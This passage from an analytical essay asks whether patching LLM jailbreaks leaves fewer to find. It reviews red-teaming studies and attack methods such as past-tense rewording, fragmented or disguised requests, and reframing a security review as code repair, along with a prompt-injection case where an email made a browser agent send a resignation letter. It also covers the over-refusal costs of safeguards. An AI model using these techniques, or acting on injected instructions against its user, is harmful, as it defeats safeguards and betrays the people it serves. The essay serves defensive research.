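The update worked almost as well on the published classical-Chinese attack, which the classifier had not trained on, as on Sangfor's own examples. In the tests of other jailbreak techniques, including role-play, only the score for the published attack with mathematical symbols rose by more than a few points, and that gain disappeared at the next update. The scores for two of the harmful subjects also rose, by about 10 and 6 points, but neither passed 72 until Sangfor fixed it separately. On customer traffic, the scores for role-play and mathematical symbols rose above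 95 only when Sangfor made separate fixes for them.

Sangfor needed fixes for 15 new threats in about two months, or one every four days. An automated system completed 14 of them, and the six that Ming and colleagues describe took 16 to 24 hours each. The system did not complete a fix for an attack in languages with little available text, in which the models that wrote the training examples were weak. At a day per fix, a company can keep up with that rate of new threats, but these figures don't show whether new threats were becoming rarer.

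*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found a similar gap between known and unknown attacks. Leading safety classifiers stopped as few as 12% of jailbreaks of kinds they had not trained on. The paper's own classifier reached 100% after a median of two updates. Developers can also try to train ahead of attackers. The classifier in *DARWIN* (2026), trained continuously against an automated attacker that keeps changing its methods, caught an average of 95% of unsafe content on nine standard tests. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that defences with excellent results against known attacks mostly failed once attackers adapted to them.

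### A blind spot in refusal training

Instead of retraining a classifier, a developer can train the model itself to refuse. The model already understands harmful requests in many forms, so it might need only a few examples to learn to refuse them all. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) reports that refusals tend to carry over from one language to another, but not always from one tense to another.

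Andriushchenko and Flammarion reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests, but to 57% of the reworded ones on the first attempt and 88% within 20 attempts. The rate rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 2% to 78% for o1-preview, which reasons before it answers. GPT-4 judged the answers for these figures. With a stricter judge, GPT-4o's rate was 65%. Some of o1-preview's answers were also too general to be of much use.

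The study also compared past-tense questions with an older attack that adds strings of characters to requests, using strings found by an automated search on another model. By the stricter judge's count, the strings worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% to the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense questions worked on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's resistance to the strings did not extend to requests put in the past tense.

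The researchers then fixed the problem in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained it on 394 past-tense versions of half the requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in varying amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested it on the other half of the requests, and on harmless ones about similar subjects:

| Refusals as a share of training examples | Harmful past-tense requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
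|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The fix worked on past-tense requests that the model had not trained on, but a model that refused all of them also refused seven times as many harmless requests as before. Raising the share of refusals in the training data from 5% to 30% gave no further protection and nearly tripled the number of harmless requests refused. Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought that more training data would probably improve the trade-off. The harmless requests were deliberately borderline, so ordinary users would have met fewer refusals.

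Nobody appears to have published a retest of the past-tense jailbreak on the leading models of 2026. Published attacks generally succeed less often on newer Llama and GPT models, according to *JailMeter* (2026), but progress on simple rewordings has been uneven. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested persuasive rewordings, each sent once with no adjustment. They succeeded 3.00% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on its successor, Fable 5.1. If attempts were independent, 20 attempts would produce at least one harmful answer about 8% of the time on Fable 5 and about 80% of the time on Fable 5.1.

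### Giving the safeguard more to see

Some jailbreaks get past a safety classifier because its input includes too little of the conversation. Anthropic's older Constitutional Classifiers system screened the request with one classifier and the answer with another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two families of attack that exploited this separation. One scattered the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text. The other got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so well that only someone who had also read the request could understand it.

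Anthropic built one classifier that reads the answer together with the request, instead of training the old classifiers on examples of each disguise. The new design makes such disguises harder to find in general. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the old design, and 2 in 226,000 to the new one. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions.

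The new rate is less than half the old one, but with so few jailbreaks, chance alone would produce a result this good about a quarter of the time. Two later designs, which also read the whole exchange, had 6 serious jailbreaks in 767,000 queries. Including them lowers that probability to about 5%. The improvement is probably real, although the later tests used different questions and rewards. Experts working outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks for one of these designs.

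The latest design also monitors the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model calculates as it writes. The model has to interpret a disguised request to answer it, so a probe might detect the harmful meaning whatever the disguise. Probes also add little computation, because the model has already done most of the calculation.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not gone into its training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier. The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. This partly answers the worry that layered safeguards may all fail on the same jailbreaks. However, the red-teamers had not designed their attacks to fool a probe, and the probe flagged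 more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. A probe also reads the activity of one model, so the developer has to train a new probe for the next model.

### The fix for Claude Fable 5

Outsiders have trouble judging how far a fix reaches, as one that Anthropic made in June 2026 shows. The export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had given the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

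Anthropic considered this a borderline case. In one instance the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Even so, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, which it said blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in more than 99% of cases. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead.

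The 99% is the share of attempts with one known technique that the classifier stops. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it made or how much they varied, so the figure certainly covers close copies of the reported jailbreak and may cover rewordings. It doesn't measure how often somebody could disguise a security review as some other routine task, or how well the classifier works against an attacker who changes the request after every block. It also doesn't measure what share of all the cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 the fix removed, which could be nearly all of them or almost none.

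Even for the known technique, the remaining 1% could matter if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. Anthropic responds that the few cases that get through may contain information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a better way to test patching. When red-teamers find a jailbreak, the developer makes several edited versions of it and gives each one to a different red-teamer. The developer could then patch the original and record how many edited versions still work, which would show how far the patch reaches. It could also record how long each red-teamer takes to get a failed version working again.

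Moussouris had argued before the fix that any block on this behaviour would make the model worse for defenders. Defenders need to find flaws in software, repair them and test the repairs, and the requests in the report were for exactly this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The evaluation company Mercor reported in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* that the model's score on diagnosing faults in running software fell from 69.7% to 50.3% after the fix. Its score on connecting software systems fell by only two points, and it did about as well as before on professional-services tasks. The fix therefore mainly hurt performance on the kind of work that most resembles the jailbreak. Moussouris objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most of the organisations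 affected would never qualify for the less restricted version, Mythos 5.

Anthropic later reversed part of the policy. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that users may use the new model to find vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them. This change and more precise classifiers cut cyber safeguard interventions per coding session by about 60%. Under the new policy, most of what the Amazon researchers obtained from Fable 5 would not count as a jailbreak of Fable 5.1. As Spring's definition of a vulnerability implies, a developer can shrink the pool of jailbreaks by changing its rules, without making anything harder for an attacker to obtain.

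### The price in harmless requests

Each fix can add false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Discussing a different restriction on Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

Suppose each fix wrongly blocks a random 0.01% of harmless requests. After k fixes, the share blocked is

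1 − (1 − 0.0001)^k.

In the earlier example of a system with 50 flaws, 25 fixes would double the attacker's wait and block 0.25% of harmless requests, which most developers would accept. In the system with a million flaws, 5,000 fixes would lengthen the wait from 200 hours to 201 and block 39% of harmless requests, which would drive users away.

If each fix removed 1,000 flaws from the system with a million, 500 fixes would double the wait for the next jailbreak and block only about 5% of harmless requests. Patching a dense pool of jailbreaks is therefore practical only if each fix removes many at once, or if the developer can keep false positives from accumulating.

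A fix can sometimes reach beyond the jailbreak it was made for. Sangfor's classifier originally caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. Ming and colleagues retrained it on both harmful and harmless role-play so that it would not treat role-play itself as a sign of danger. It then caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones, so nearly all the benefit was fewer false positives.

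Anthropic also reduced false positives in biology. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it could not yet separate dangerous requests from legitimate ones well enough. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. The number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly get through, but research in areas such as virology still does not.

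Anthropic checked that the retrained classifier still generally blocked harmful requests, but didn't publish how many the classifier missed. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the 85% came from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, and how much from blocking fewer requests overall.

Similar doubts apply to the finding in *Rapid Response* that fixes add few refusals. Peng and colleagues adjusted the retrained classifier to keep refusals at their original level, and found that refusals rose only minimally on a collection of real conversations. But they had also trained the classifier on harmless requests from that collection, so it may have done better on them than it would on other people's requests.

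Retraining on harmless examples works when their text differs from that of harmful ones, as a role-play about a dragon differs from one about making a weapon. But a defender and an attacker may ask for the same repair to the same code, and training on the text can't separate their requests. The developer then has to refuse both, help both, or find out who is asking. Anthropic has done some vetting of this kind, giving approved security workers and biologists access to less restricted models.

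### Can a fix create new jailbreaks?

In software, a patch can introduce a new flaw or only partly fix the old one. Retraining changes many of a model's responses at once, so a fix for one jailbreak could plausibly make another one work. No published study appears to have counted jailbreaks that worked only after a fix.

Sangfor's scores are the closest evidence. After the update for classical Chinese, the classifier scored 78.2 on the published attack with mathematical symbols. That score fell to 70.8 after the next update, which dealt with misinformation about territorial disputes. In the role-play update, Ming and colleagues added a stage of training that raised the scores on all five threats fixed so far, but lowered the score on mathematical symbols, which Sangfor had not yet fixed, from 73.2 to 68.7.

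These drops might mean that more attacks got through, but the score also falls when a classifier blocks more harmless requests. The scores might also change by a few points by chance if the training were repeated. Still, the second drop points to a difficulty, because Sangfor releases an update only if no earlier threat's score has fallen by more than five points, and it can't run that check on threats that nobody has reported.

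Relaxing a safeguard can also add jailbreaks. The persuasive rewordings almost never worked on Fable 5, but they worked about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released with less restrictive classifiers. The change of model could equally explain the increase.

A direct test of whether a fix creates new jailbreaks would run the same large set of attacks before and after the fix, and count those that succeed only afterwards. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the tester would also have to run the set twice on the unpatched model. Suppose 8 attacks in 1,000 fail before the fix and succeed after it. If 8 also go from failure to success between the two runs on the unpatched model, there is no sign that the fix created any jailbreaks, but if none do, the fix probably created most of the 8. A developer that keeps its old model version and its red team's failed attempts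 could make this comparison after every fix.

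## Do old jailbreaks work on new model versions?

Each new version of a model is a rough natural experiment on whether fixing jailbreaks leaves fewer to find, because the developer has usually had months to block those reported in the previous version. Testers can run the old jailbreaks on the new version and count how many still work. They can also search the new version from scratch and record how long it takes to find others. If the fixes stopped only known jailbreaks, fewer of the old ones would work, but finding others would take as long as before.

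Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours on version 1 of a model and find 40 jailbreaks, one every 25 hours. The developer then releases version 2, and 36 of the 40 fail on it. If testers find only four jailbreaks in another 1,000 hours, attackers must search ten times as long for each one, and the fixes have left fewer to find. If testers find 40 again, attackers are hardly worse off, even though 90% of the old jailbreaks have stopped working.

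In the second case, version 1 may have had so many jailbreaks that the fixes made no difference, or version 2 may have introduced new ones. To find out which, the testers could run the 40 new jailbreaks on version 1. If most of them work, they already existed and nobody had found them. If most of them fail, version 2 probably introduced them.

### Old jailbreaks on newer models

In 2023, attackers often didn't need to search for a new jailbreak. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 131 communities that shared them. According to Failure First's summary of the paper, five of the prompts had success rates of 95% and had stayed online for more than 240 days. Staying online that long doesn't prove that a prompt worked the whole time, but developers had evidently not stopped these five.

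By July 2026, published jailbreaks generally did worse on newer models. *JailMeter* applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and tested the resulting 660 attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models. It counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a complete answer to the original question. Success rates fell in the newer models, most clearly within the same model family.

Some small models resisted jailbreaks better than larger ones only because they couldn't follow the attack's complicated instructions and gave incoherent or off-topic answers. Newer, more capable models lack this accidental protection, so we would expect old jailbreaks to work better on them if developers had changed nothing else. The old jailbreaks worked less well, which is some evidence that safety training improved.

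However, the researchers wrote each attack only once, using Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini when a method needed a model to work on. Some of the 11 methods normally rewrite a prompt repeatedly in response to the target's refusals. Because the prompts stayed fixed, the test shows whether an old jailbreak still works on a newer model, but not whether the same method would quickly find another one. He and Li (2026) similarly note in *For Research Purpose Only* that a model update can easily stop fixed prompts from working, whereas attacks that adapt to the target usually do better on leading models.

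The survival rate also depends on whether testers may edit the old jailbreak. Timm and colleagues reused the mechanisms of public jailbreaks without the exact wording, which companies tend to patch, and hundreds of their variants still worked on two of the four leading models. *REPRO* (2026), which describes an automated attacker, reports that jailbreaks found on earlier versions of Grok often worked on later ones with minimal changes, but it does not measure how often. A developer could therefore block the exact wording of every old jailbreak, and attackers might still need only small edits to make them work again.

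### Why models share jailbreaks

Jailbreaks often work on models other than the one they were found on. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to predict when this happens. They compared 20 downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To measure how alike two models are internally, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the numbers each model calculated about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly.

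The similarity of two models is the number of neighbouring pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either:

|G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|,

where G₁ and G₂ are the two sets of pairs. If the models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the similarity would be 50/150, or one-third.

Angell and colleagues then tested every model on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests, and collected ten answers to each. They scored the answers for being harmful and useful, and used a jailbreak's average score on one model as its strength. They checked how well this strength predicted whether the jailbreak would get at least one harmful, useful answer from another model. It predicted this well for all highly similar pairs of models and for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for jailbreaks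 to carry over.

Similar models might share jailbreaks for some other reason, such as similar safety training. To test whether similarity itself is a cause, the researchers made some models more alike. They trained a "student" model from one family to imitate a "teacher" from another, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safeguards. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

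Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked more often on the teacher, in all three pairs tested. The teacher had not changed, so the increase must have come from changes in the student. This is good evidence that making models more alike makes them share more jailbreaks, though the training may also have changed the student in ways the similarity score doesn't measure. Transfer also didn't track that score exactly.

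Successive versions of a model probably share much of their training data. Angell and colleagues' results therefore suggest that strong jailbreaks will often work on the next version unless the developer prevents it. But having similar training data may matter less than starting from the same trained model.

### Retraining without fixing anything

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict general text before any safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to jailbreaks when someone repeats this training without fixing anything. They used small models that other researchers had pretrained three times on each of 25 collections of text, changing only the random starting values and the order of the text. Chang and colleagues then gave each pretrained model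 the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared the models in pairs. A jailbreak is "reliable" here if the model failed to refuse it at least nine times in ten.

| What the two models share | Correlation between their results | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model |
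|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The correlations are corrected for the noise from sampling only 20 answers per prompt, but the percentages are not. This is probably part of why even two models built on the same pretrained model shared only 75% of their reliable jailbreaks.

A developer who replaced one of these models with another pretrained on the same data could truthfully say that 39% of the known reliable jailbreaks were no longer reliable, without having fixed any of them. On average, about as many other jailbreaks would have become reliable, because the two models differ only by chance.

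When Chang and colleagues repeated only a model's safety training, the attack template that had worked best, out of 91, was still the best in 67% of cases, compared with 27% when the pretraining also differed. Old jailbreaks should therefore survive more often when developers update an existing pretrained model than when they pretrain a new one, even on the same data.

These models had a billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and nobody has repeated the experiment at full scale. Chang and colleagues also counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if it contained nothing harmful. Still, the experiment gives a baseline for how many old jailbreaks would have stopped working anyway, which studies of old jailbreaks usually lack.

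### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5

Testing old jailbreaks on a new version is biased. People keep jailbreaks that worked on the old version, and those jailbreaks would probably do worse on almost any other model. FAR.AI's 1,500 variants largely avoid this bias because nobody tailored them to a particular model. If fewer of them work on a new version, jailbreaks of this kind have become less common.

Timm and colleagues ran the test on Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and on Grok 4.5 two weeks later. Of the 500 expert variants, ten were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. The random variants also produced more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

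If fixes for reported jailbreaks had been depleting a shared pool, we would expect the number of working jailbreaks to fall in several domains, because the same primitives appear in all of them. A safeguard aimed specifically at biology fits the results better. It could have blocked all ten jailbreaks, and many unreported ones, without making it harder to get help with explosives.

The fall from ten to zero might exaggerate the improvement. A variant that worked on 76% of requests in the older version and 74% in the newer one would drop out of the count because it no longer met FAR.AI's threshold. FAR.AI's automated judges also missed about a third of the harmful answers in biology, more than in any other domain, which made it harder for any variant to reach the threshold. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, the chance that ten independent jailbreaks would all work only on the older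 one would be about 1 in 1,000. But these ten probably shared techniques, which would make that outcome more likely.

The tests also allowed Grok 4.5 to give longer answers than Grok 4.3. This probably made little difference, because Grok 4.3's length limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers.

### Searching each version afresh

FAR.AI used the same list of attacks on both versions of Grok. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, searched each version separately, with equal effort, and then tried the results on the others. The study covers four generations of Gemma, a family of models that Google lets anyone download. An automated search repeatedly altered and recombined attacks, keeping the best one for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. Mitra ran it three times on each generation:

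| | Gemma 1 (2024) | Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 3 (2025) | Gemma 4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Harmful answers to attacks from the fresh search | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |

When Mitra ran the attacks found on each Gemma generation against the other generations, only 1.4% to 7.9% got harmful answers. On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, these attacks succeeded less often than plain requests, although the two sets of requests probably covered the types of harm in different proportions. Gemma 2's jailbreaks rarely worked on Gemma 3, but a new search succeeded much more often on Gemma 3 than on Gemma 2, so testing only the old jailbreaks would have made Gemma 3 look well protected.

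Attacks found on a newer model also mostly failed on older ones. About a third of the attacks that Mitra's search produced for Gemma 3 worked on it, but no more than 7.9% worked on either earlier generation. At least three-quarters of the jailbreaks found on Gemma 3 must therefore have failed on Gemma 1, and the same is true for Gemma 2. So most of them were not old jailbreaks that earlier searches had missed. Google can't have patched its older models against attacks that did not yet exist, so jailbreaks can fail on another generation without anyone having fixed them.

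This applies only to exact prompts, but the mechanisms behind them may have been the same throughout. More of the attacks might have carried over if Mitra had allowed a few edits. Older models may also have failed to follow some of the newer attacks, as the small models did in *JailMeter*.

At most about 7% of the jailbreaks that worked on Gemma 3 still worked on Gemma 4, and the success rate of a fresh search fell by almost two-thirds. As with Grok, the improvement was uneven, with success falling from 83% to 2% on cybercrime requests but only from 80% to 53% on misinformation requests.

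Three searches per generation are too few to establish these differences with the usual statistical confidence, though every search of Gemma 3 did better than every search of Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. The models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, so each new generation changed more than the safeguards. Mitra used a small AI model to judge the answers. A larger model checked 46 answers that the small one had labeled harmful, and labeled 34 of them harmful too.

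*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a similar pattern for much stronger models. Well-known disguises, such as encodings and stock role-play prompts, worked on only 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5, with about 47,000 attempts on each model. This is the same study in which persuasive rewordings worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5.

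A new search for jailbreaks succeeded much more often. In this attack, another AI model writes several versions of a prompt, drops the ones that do badly and develops the rest. It succeeded on 8.5% of 7,826 harmful requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. The types of request that succeeded also changed from model to model. When Franco pooled the results of this attack with those of the persuasive rewordings, requests to develop exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 but never on either version of Fable. Requests about psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time on Fable 5.1, the highest rate for any type of request in the study.

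Fable 5 also left many more prompts unanswered than Opus 4.8 did. The search worked on 9.7% of the prompts that Fable 5 answered, 10.1% of those that Opus 4.8 answered, and 12.1% of those that Fable 5.1 answered. Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 in this test therefore came mostly from answering fewer prompts. The figures for Fable 5.1 are less certain because Franco attacked it with a newer and possibly stronger model than the one used on the other two.

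The best evidence that new jailbreaks are becoming harder to find is still Davies's account of universal jailbreaks in biology, where the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to seven hours. Both results improved in that case, but the two systems may not have been versions of the same model.

### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on a leading commercial model that tests one fixed set of jailbreaks on every version and also searches each version for new ones with equal effort. Mitra's study of Gemma comes closest, but it is small and uses only automated attacks.

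Benchmarks that change too much between releases can't show whether old jailbreaks still work on new models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 19.8 points for text models in the previous release. It cautions that this isn't direct evidence that models have become safer, because the models, harmful requests, attacks and judges all differed between the releases.

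Changing how answers are judged can reverse a conclusion. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports one test in which translating harmful requests into less widely used languages worked 96.0% of the time according to a keyword search, but only 2.7% of the time according to an AI judge. Mitra's study has a milder version of the same problem. Attacks from other generations worked on Gemma 3 around 5% of the time, but the rate rises to about 45% if every answer that isn't a refusal counts as a success.

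Even with the same attacks and the same judge, small differences between versions may be due to chance in training. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the average rate at which a single model failed to refuse jailbreaks was typically 3.44 percentage points away from the average for models trained on the same data. The typical error in comparing two such models is 3.44 × √2, or about 4.9 points. If large models vary as much, a 5-point drop in this rate between versions may also be due to chance.

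To run the full experiment, a developer would have to keep its old model versions and the safety classifiers that protected them. It could then test every version on a large set of attacks that nobody had tailored to any version, as FAR.AI did. At FAR.AI's prices, this would cost a few thousand dollars per version for models like Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The fresh search would take more work. Red-teamers with similar experience would each spend the same number of hours attacking one version. None of them could have attacked the other versions, because they would carry over what they had learned. The developer would record every hour and then test each newly found jailbreak on all the other versions. If the time per find rose from 10 hours to 30 and then to 90 over three versions, jailbreaks would be getting rarer or harder to find. If it stayed at 10 hours and most of the newly found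 jailbreaks failed on older versions, new jailbreaks would be replacing the ones that had been fixed.

Outsiders can already do this with downloadable models such as Gemma, because their copies of the old versions never change. For a model that runs only on a company's servers, outsiders need the company's help once it has withdrawn the old version or changed its safeguards.

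## What does this imply for safety that relies on patching?

Nobody yet knows how many jailbreaks a leading model has or how varied they are, but developers and governments still have to decide how much to rely on patching. A policy that suits a model with few jailbreaks would waste a great deal of money on a model with many.

### If there are few jailbreaks

A developer whose system has few jailbreaks should pay people to find them and fix every one. In the earlier example with 50 flaws, finding the first costs $10,000 of hunters' time and finding the last costs $500,000. Finding the first 25 costs about $340,000, and fixing them doubles the time an attacker needs to find a flaw. In the system with a million flaws, doubling that time would cost about $6.9 billion.

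The developer also has to act quickly. Under coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in software, whoever finds a flaw gives the developer a set period, commonly 90 days, to fix it before the details become public. Lbath and colleagues point out that this assumes nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. That assumption is riskier when there are few flaws to find. If there are 50, all equally easy to find, the next one an attacker finds has a 1 in 50 chance of being the reported one, compared with one in a million in the larger system. But a company that hosts its own model should rarely need 90 days, since its users have nothing to install.

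Keeping a jailbreak secret after the fix gains little, and it may leave other companies' models open to the same technique.

### If many jailbreaks share a few weaknesses

Even when there are many jailbreaks left to find, fixing them is still worthwhile if they exploit only a few mechanisms. The developer should use each report to look for the underlying mechanism, and keep working on the fix until close variants of the reported jailbreak also fail.

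According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of break-ins led to safer defaults that have made them rare. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) points out that separating commands from data protects a database completely. If someone reports a place where he forgot to do this, fixing the mistake restores complete protection. He argues that if the defence worked only 99% of the time, nothing people do online with such databases would be safe.

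Companies and researchers disagree about whether models allow anything similar. Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The *Rapid Response* experiments support their claim for variants of a known technique, but Sangfor's results suggest that blocking one technique does little to stop others.

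With this kind of pool, a bounty should pay well for a new mechanism and very little for another variant of an old one. Companies would also gain a lot from sharing reports, since one mechanism may affect several models, but current rules discourage sharing. OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and neither agreement clearly allows participants to warn other developers.

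Some companies are hard to reach. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on one that has handled software flaws since 1988. It would tell every affected developer about a jailbreak at once, give them a limited time to fix it, and publish figures on how long fixes take. Keeping the jailbreak secret makes sense during that time, but keeping it secret permanently would hide the mechanism from people who might work out how to remove it.

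### If the weaknesses are numerous too

When the pool is dense and its mechanisms are numerous, the developer should assume that attackers will get through and limit the damage they can do. Security specialists give this advice about prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads). In December 2025, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

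OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to find such attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser. In one test, the attacker planted an email containing instructions in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it read the email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who gets through can do anything the model's tools allow, and to restrict those tools with ordinary software. A model that reads emails from strangers should have no more power than the strangers do. If the remaining risk is too high for a system, he suggests that a language model may be a bad choice for it. OpenAI designed its agent to ask for confirmation before it buys something or sends an email.

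OpenAI still expects patching to help. It retrains the agent on the attacks its automated attacker finds. It hopes to find attacks before outsiders do, partly because its attacker can read reasoning that the agent doesn't show users. But if there are very many possible attacks, the company and outsiders may rarely find the same ones.

Restricting tools helps less with a chatbot, because instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous as soon as somebody has them. The developer would have to leave that knowledge out of the model or limit who can ask for it.

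Fixing public jailbreaks is worthwhile even in this pool, because a published jailbreak saves the next attacker the whole search. Suppose one becomes public every 30 days on average, at random, and the developer blocks it T days later. The share of the time during which at least one public jailbreak works is

1 − e^(−T/30).

The share is 28% if each fix takes ten days and about 3% if it takes one day, however large the pool is. Bounties and temporary secrecy also help by letting the developer block a jailbreak before others copy it, but they do little to stop a capable attacker who searches alone. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

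### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Lawfare, the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model.

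The order followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak. CyberScoop reported that officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. Accounts of the jailbreak's severity differed widely. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) gave a milder account from people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the jailbreak let the model write "proofs of concept", which security teams often use to understand and fix flaws.

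One official wanted the model kept offline until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to officials' concerns had led to the controls. Another called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

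Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had at first asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without giving any details, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

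On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique and, according to the Atlantic Council's account of the Commerce Secretary's letter, had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

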